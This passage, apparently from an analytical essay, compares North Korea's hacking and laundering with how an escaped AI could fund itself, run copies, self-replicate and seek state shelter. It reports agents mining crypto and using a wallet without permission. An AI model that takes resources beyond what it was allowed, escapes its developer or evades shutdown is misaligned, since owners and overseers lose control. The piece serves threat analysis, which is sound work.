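North Korea also relies on people who know or suspect that they are doing something wrong. *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, an online post, argues that AI agents can already hire people for physical tasks through sites such as RentAHuman, and that someone who rents a van without knowing what it is for has committed no crime. It predicts hundreds of crimes for which nobody is responsible.

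North Korea's record partly supports this, since some people who look after the laptops seem to know very little about the scheme. But people who help for a long time tend to learn enough to be guilty, as Chapman did. So an AI could probably hire people for single errands, but it would have more trouble keeping helpers who understood the risk.

An AI with no human representative would find it harder than North Korea does to make launderers keep a bargain. A North Korean with ties to the Reconnaissance General Bureau regularly met an official of the Cambodian payments company Huione Pay in person. A state can send someone to ask for its money if a launderer doesn't pay, and it will still be a customer next year. But an AI might need launderers less, if it could pay for computing directly in cryptocurrency.

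### What AI agents have earned or taken so far

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, explain why cryptocurrency suits an AI that needs money. Banks must identify their customers, but anyone or anything with a pair of cryptographic keys can have a cryptocurrency address. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) likewise points out that banks require a legal identity, which AI agents lack.

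Issuers of stablecoins can block their own tokens, as they did after the Binance theft, so Marino and Juels go too far when they write that accounts on a blockchain can never be frozen. The paper is right that exchanges are another point of control, since an AI that wanted ordinary money would usually have to go through one.

AI agents seem to earn little from honest work. *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions one that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate, it would earn about $870 a month, while the usual monthly quota for a disguised North Korean worker is at least $10,000. The example is from 2025, and today's agents could probably earn more.

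A more famous agent, Terminal of Truths, held tokens worth over $1 million on paper in 2024. According to Marino and Juels, its wallet contained a token called $GOAT, which the agent promoted until the price rose. This shows that an AI can attract speculators, but not that it could have sold the tokens for $1 million. Someone had also given the agent the wallet and the idea.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* describes ROME, an AI agent that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training. Without being prompted to, ROME tried to use the team's computers to mine cryptocurrency (earn new coins by doing calculations for a network). It also opened a connection to an outside computer. The attempt set off security alarms, and the researchers tightened their restrictions.

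In June 2026, an OpenAI research model updating a cryptocurrency trading app needed tokens to pay the fees for a test. When it couldn't get free ones, it used somebody's funded wallet without permission (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value.

Both cases show that an agent may take resources without anyone telling it to steal. The ROME case doesn't show that the agent made any money or had a use for it, and Axios gives no sum. OpenAI's model took the tokens to finish a task that people had set, rather than to save them for its own purposes. Neither agent is reported to have deceived a person to get what it took, so these incidents add little evidence about deception.

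### North Korea is still poor

The thefts have not made North Korea rich or freed it from sanctions, which suggests that stolen money buys limited power. North Korea already had an army, a territory and nuclear weapons before it first stole from a bank, so its power today is a poor measure of what the money alone could do.

An AI would have far fewer expenses than North Korea because it has no soldiers or officials to feed and would mostly need computing power. The fastest run in the Zero Energy test cost a little over $9 an hour. At $10 an hour, running one copy of such a model continuously costs $87,600 a year. The table shows how many copies different sums would support, ignoring the cost of obtaining the model.

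| Source of money | Amount | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| WaterPlum's thefts over about eight months | $10.71 million | About 120 |
| The unfrozen coins from Binance, if launderers take half | $1.7 billion | About 19,000 |

WaterPlum took only a tiny fraction of what North Korea has stolen, but that money could have kept 120 copies of an AI running. An AI could therefore support itself on thefts that hardly make the news. The money left from Binance would pay for more than twice as many copies as North Korea has hackers, by South Korea's estimate, and those copies could steal more.

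These numbers are still far below those in Karnofsky's scenario. He estimates that the first company to build a human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for a year. At $10 an hour each, running 300 million copies for a year would cost about $26 trillion. Karnofsky assumes that the company reuses the computing power it used to train the AI, so the AIs would not have to steal anything to reach that number. Theft matters more for an AI that has left its developer's computers and has to pay for its own computing power. Such an AI might be able to survive and cause a lot of harm, but the sums North Korea has stolen would not pay for enough copies to rival the human population.

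### Defenders learn too

The friend in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects society to adapt to each new trick, and some of the record supports this. Banks tightened their rules after the Bangladesh theft, and ten years later issuers and others quickly froze a large share of the coins from Binance.

But the hackers adapted too, moving from banks to cryptocurrency firms and then to those firms' suppliers. Their largest theft came a decade after the Bangladesh Bank theft. Defenders usually learned from a loss, and the hackers then found a company that hadn't learned yet. Society does push back, but it has done so too slowly to stop the amount stolen from growing.

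Faster attackers would make this worse unless defenders also became faster. At Binance, the transfers continued for almost four hours while staff worked out how to cancel the hackers' authority. An AI that acted within minutes would leave staff no time to do that. Software could refuse suspicious transfers just as quickly, and defenders can use the same models to look for weak points before an attacker does. The Zero Energy test had no active defenders, human or AI, so it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

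Large thefts also draw a large response, as the Binance theft did. North Korea can tolerate this because its hackers are safe at home.

### An AI has no territory

An AI runs on computers that belong to someone and stand in some country, where the owner or the police can switch them off.

Karnofsky replies that AIs could recruit people to rent servers and acquire property for them, and that a fairly modest amount of property safe from shutdown might be enough to house a very large number of AIs. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports that AI systems can already copy themselves without human help, so an AI with copies elsewhere could survive the loss of one server.

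An AI using this plan would be more vulnerable to raids than North Korea is. When police raided the laptop farms in Texas, North Korea lost equipment and helpers but kept its workers. If police seized the servers an AI ran on, they would seize the worker too. Copies elsewhere would survive only if investigators could not find them through the same helpers or payments, and someone would have to pay a landlord or hosting company for each extra location.

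A government could solve the problem by sheltering an AI, perhaps for a share of the money. Karnofsky mentions a similar deal, in which a government helps AIs defend some territory. The AI would then have the protection that North Korea's hackers have. But it would first have to convince a few particular officials, and it couldn't simply try other targets if they refused.
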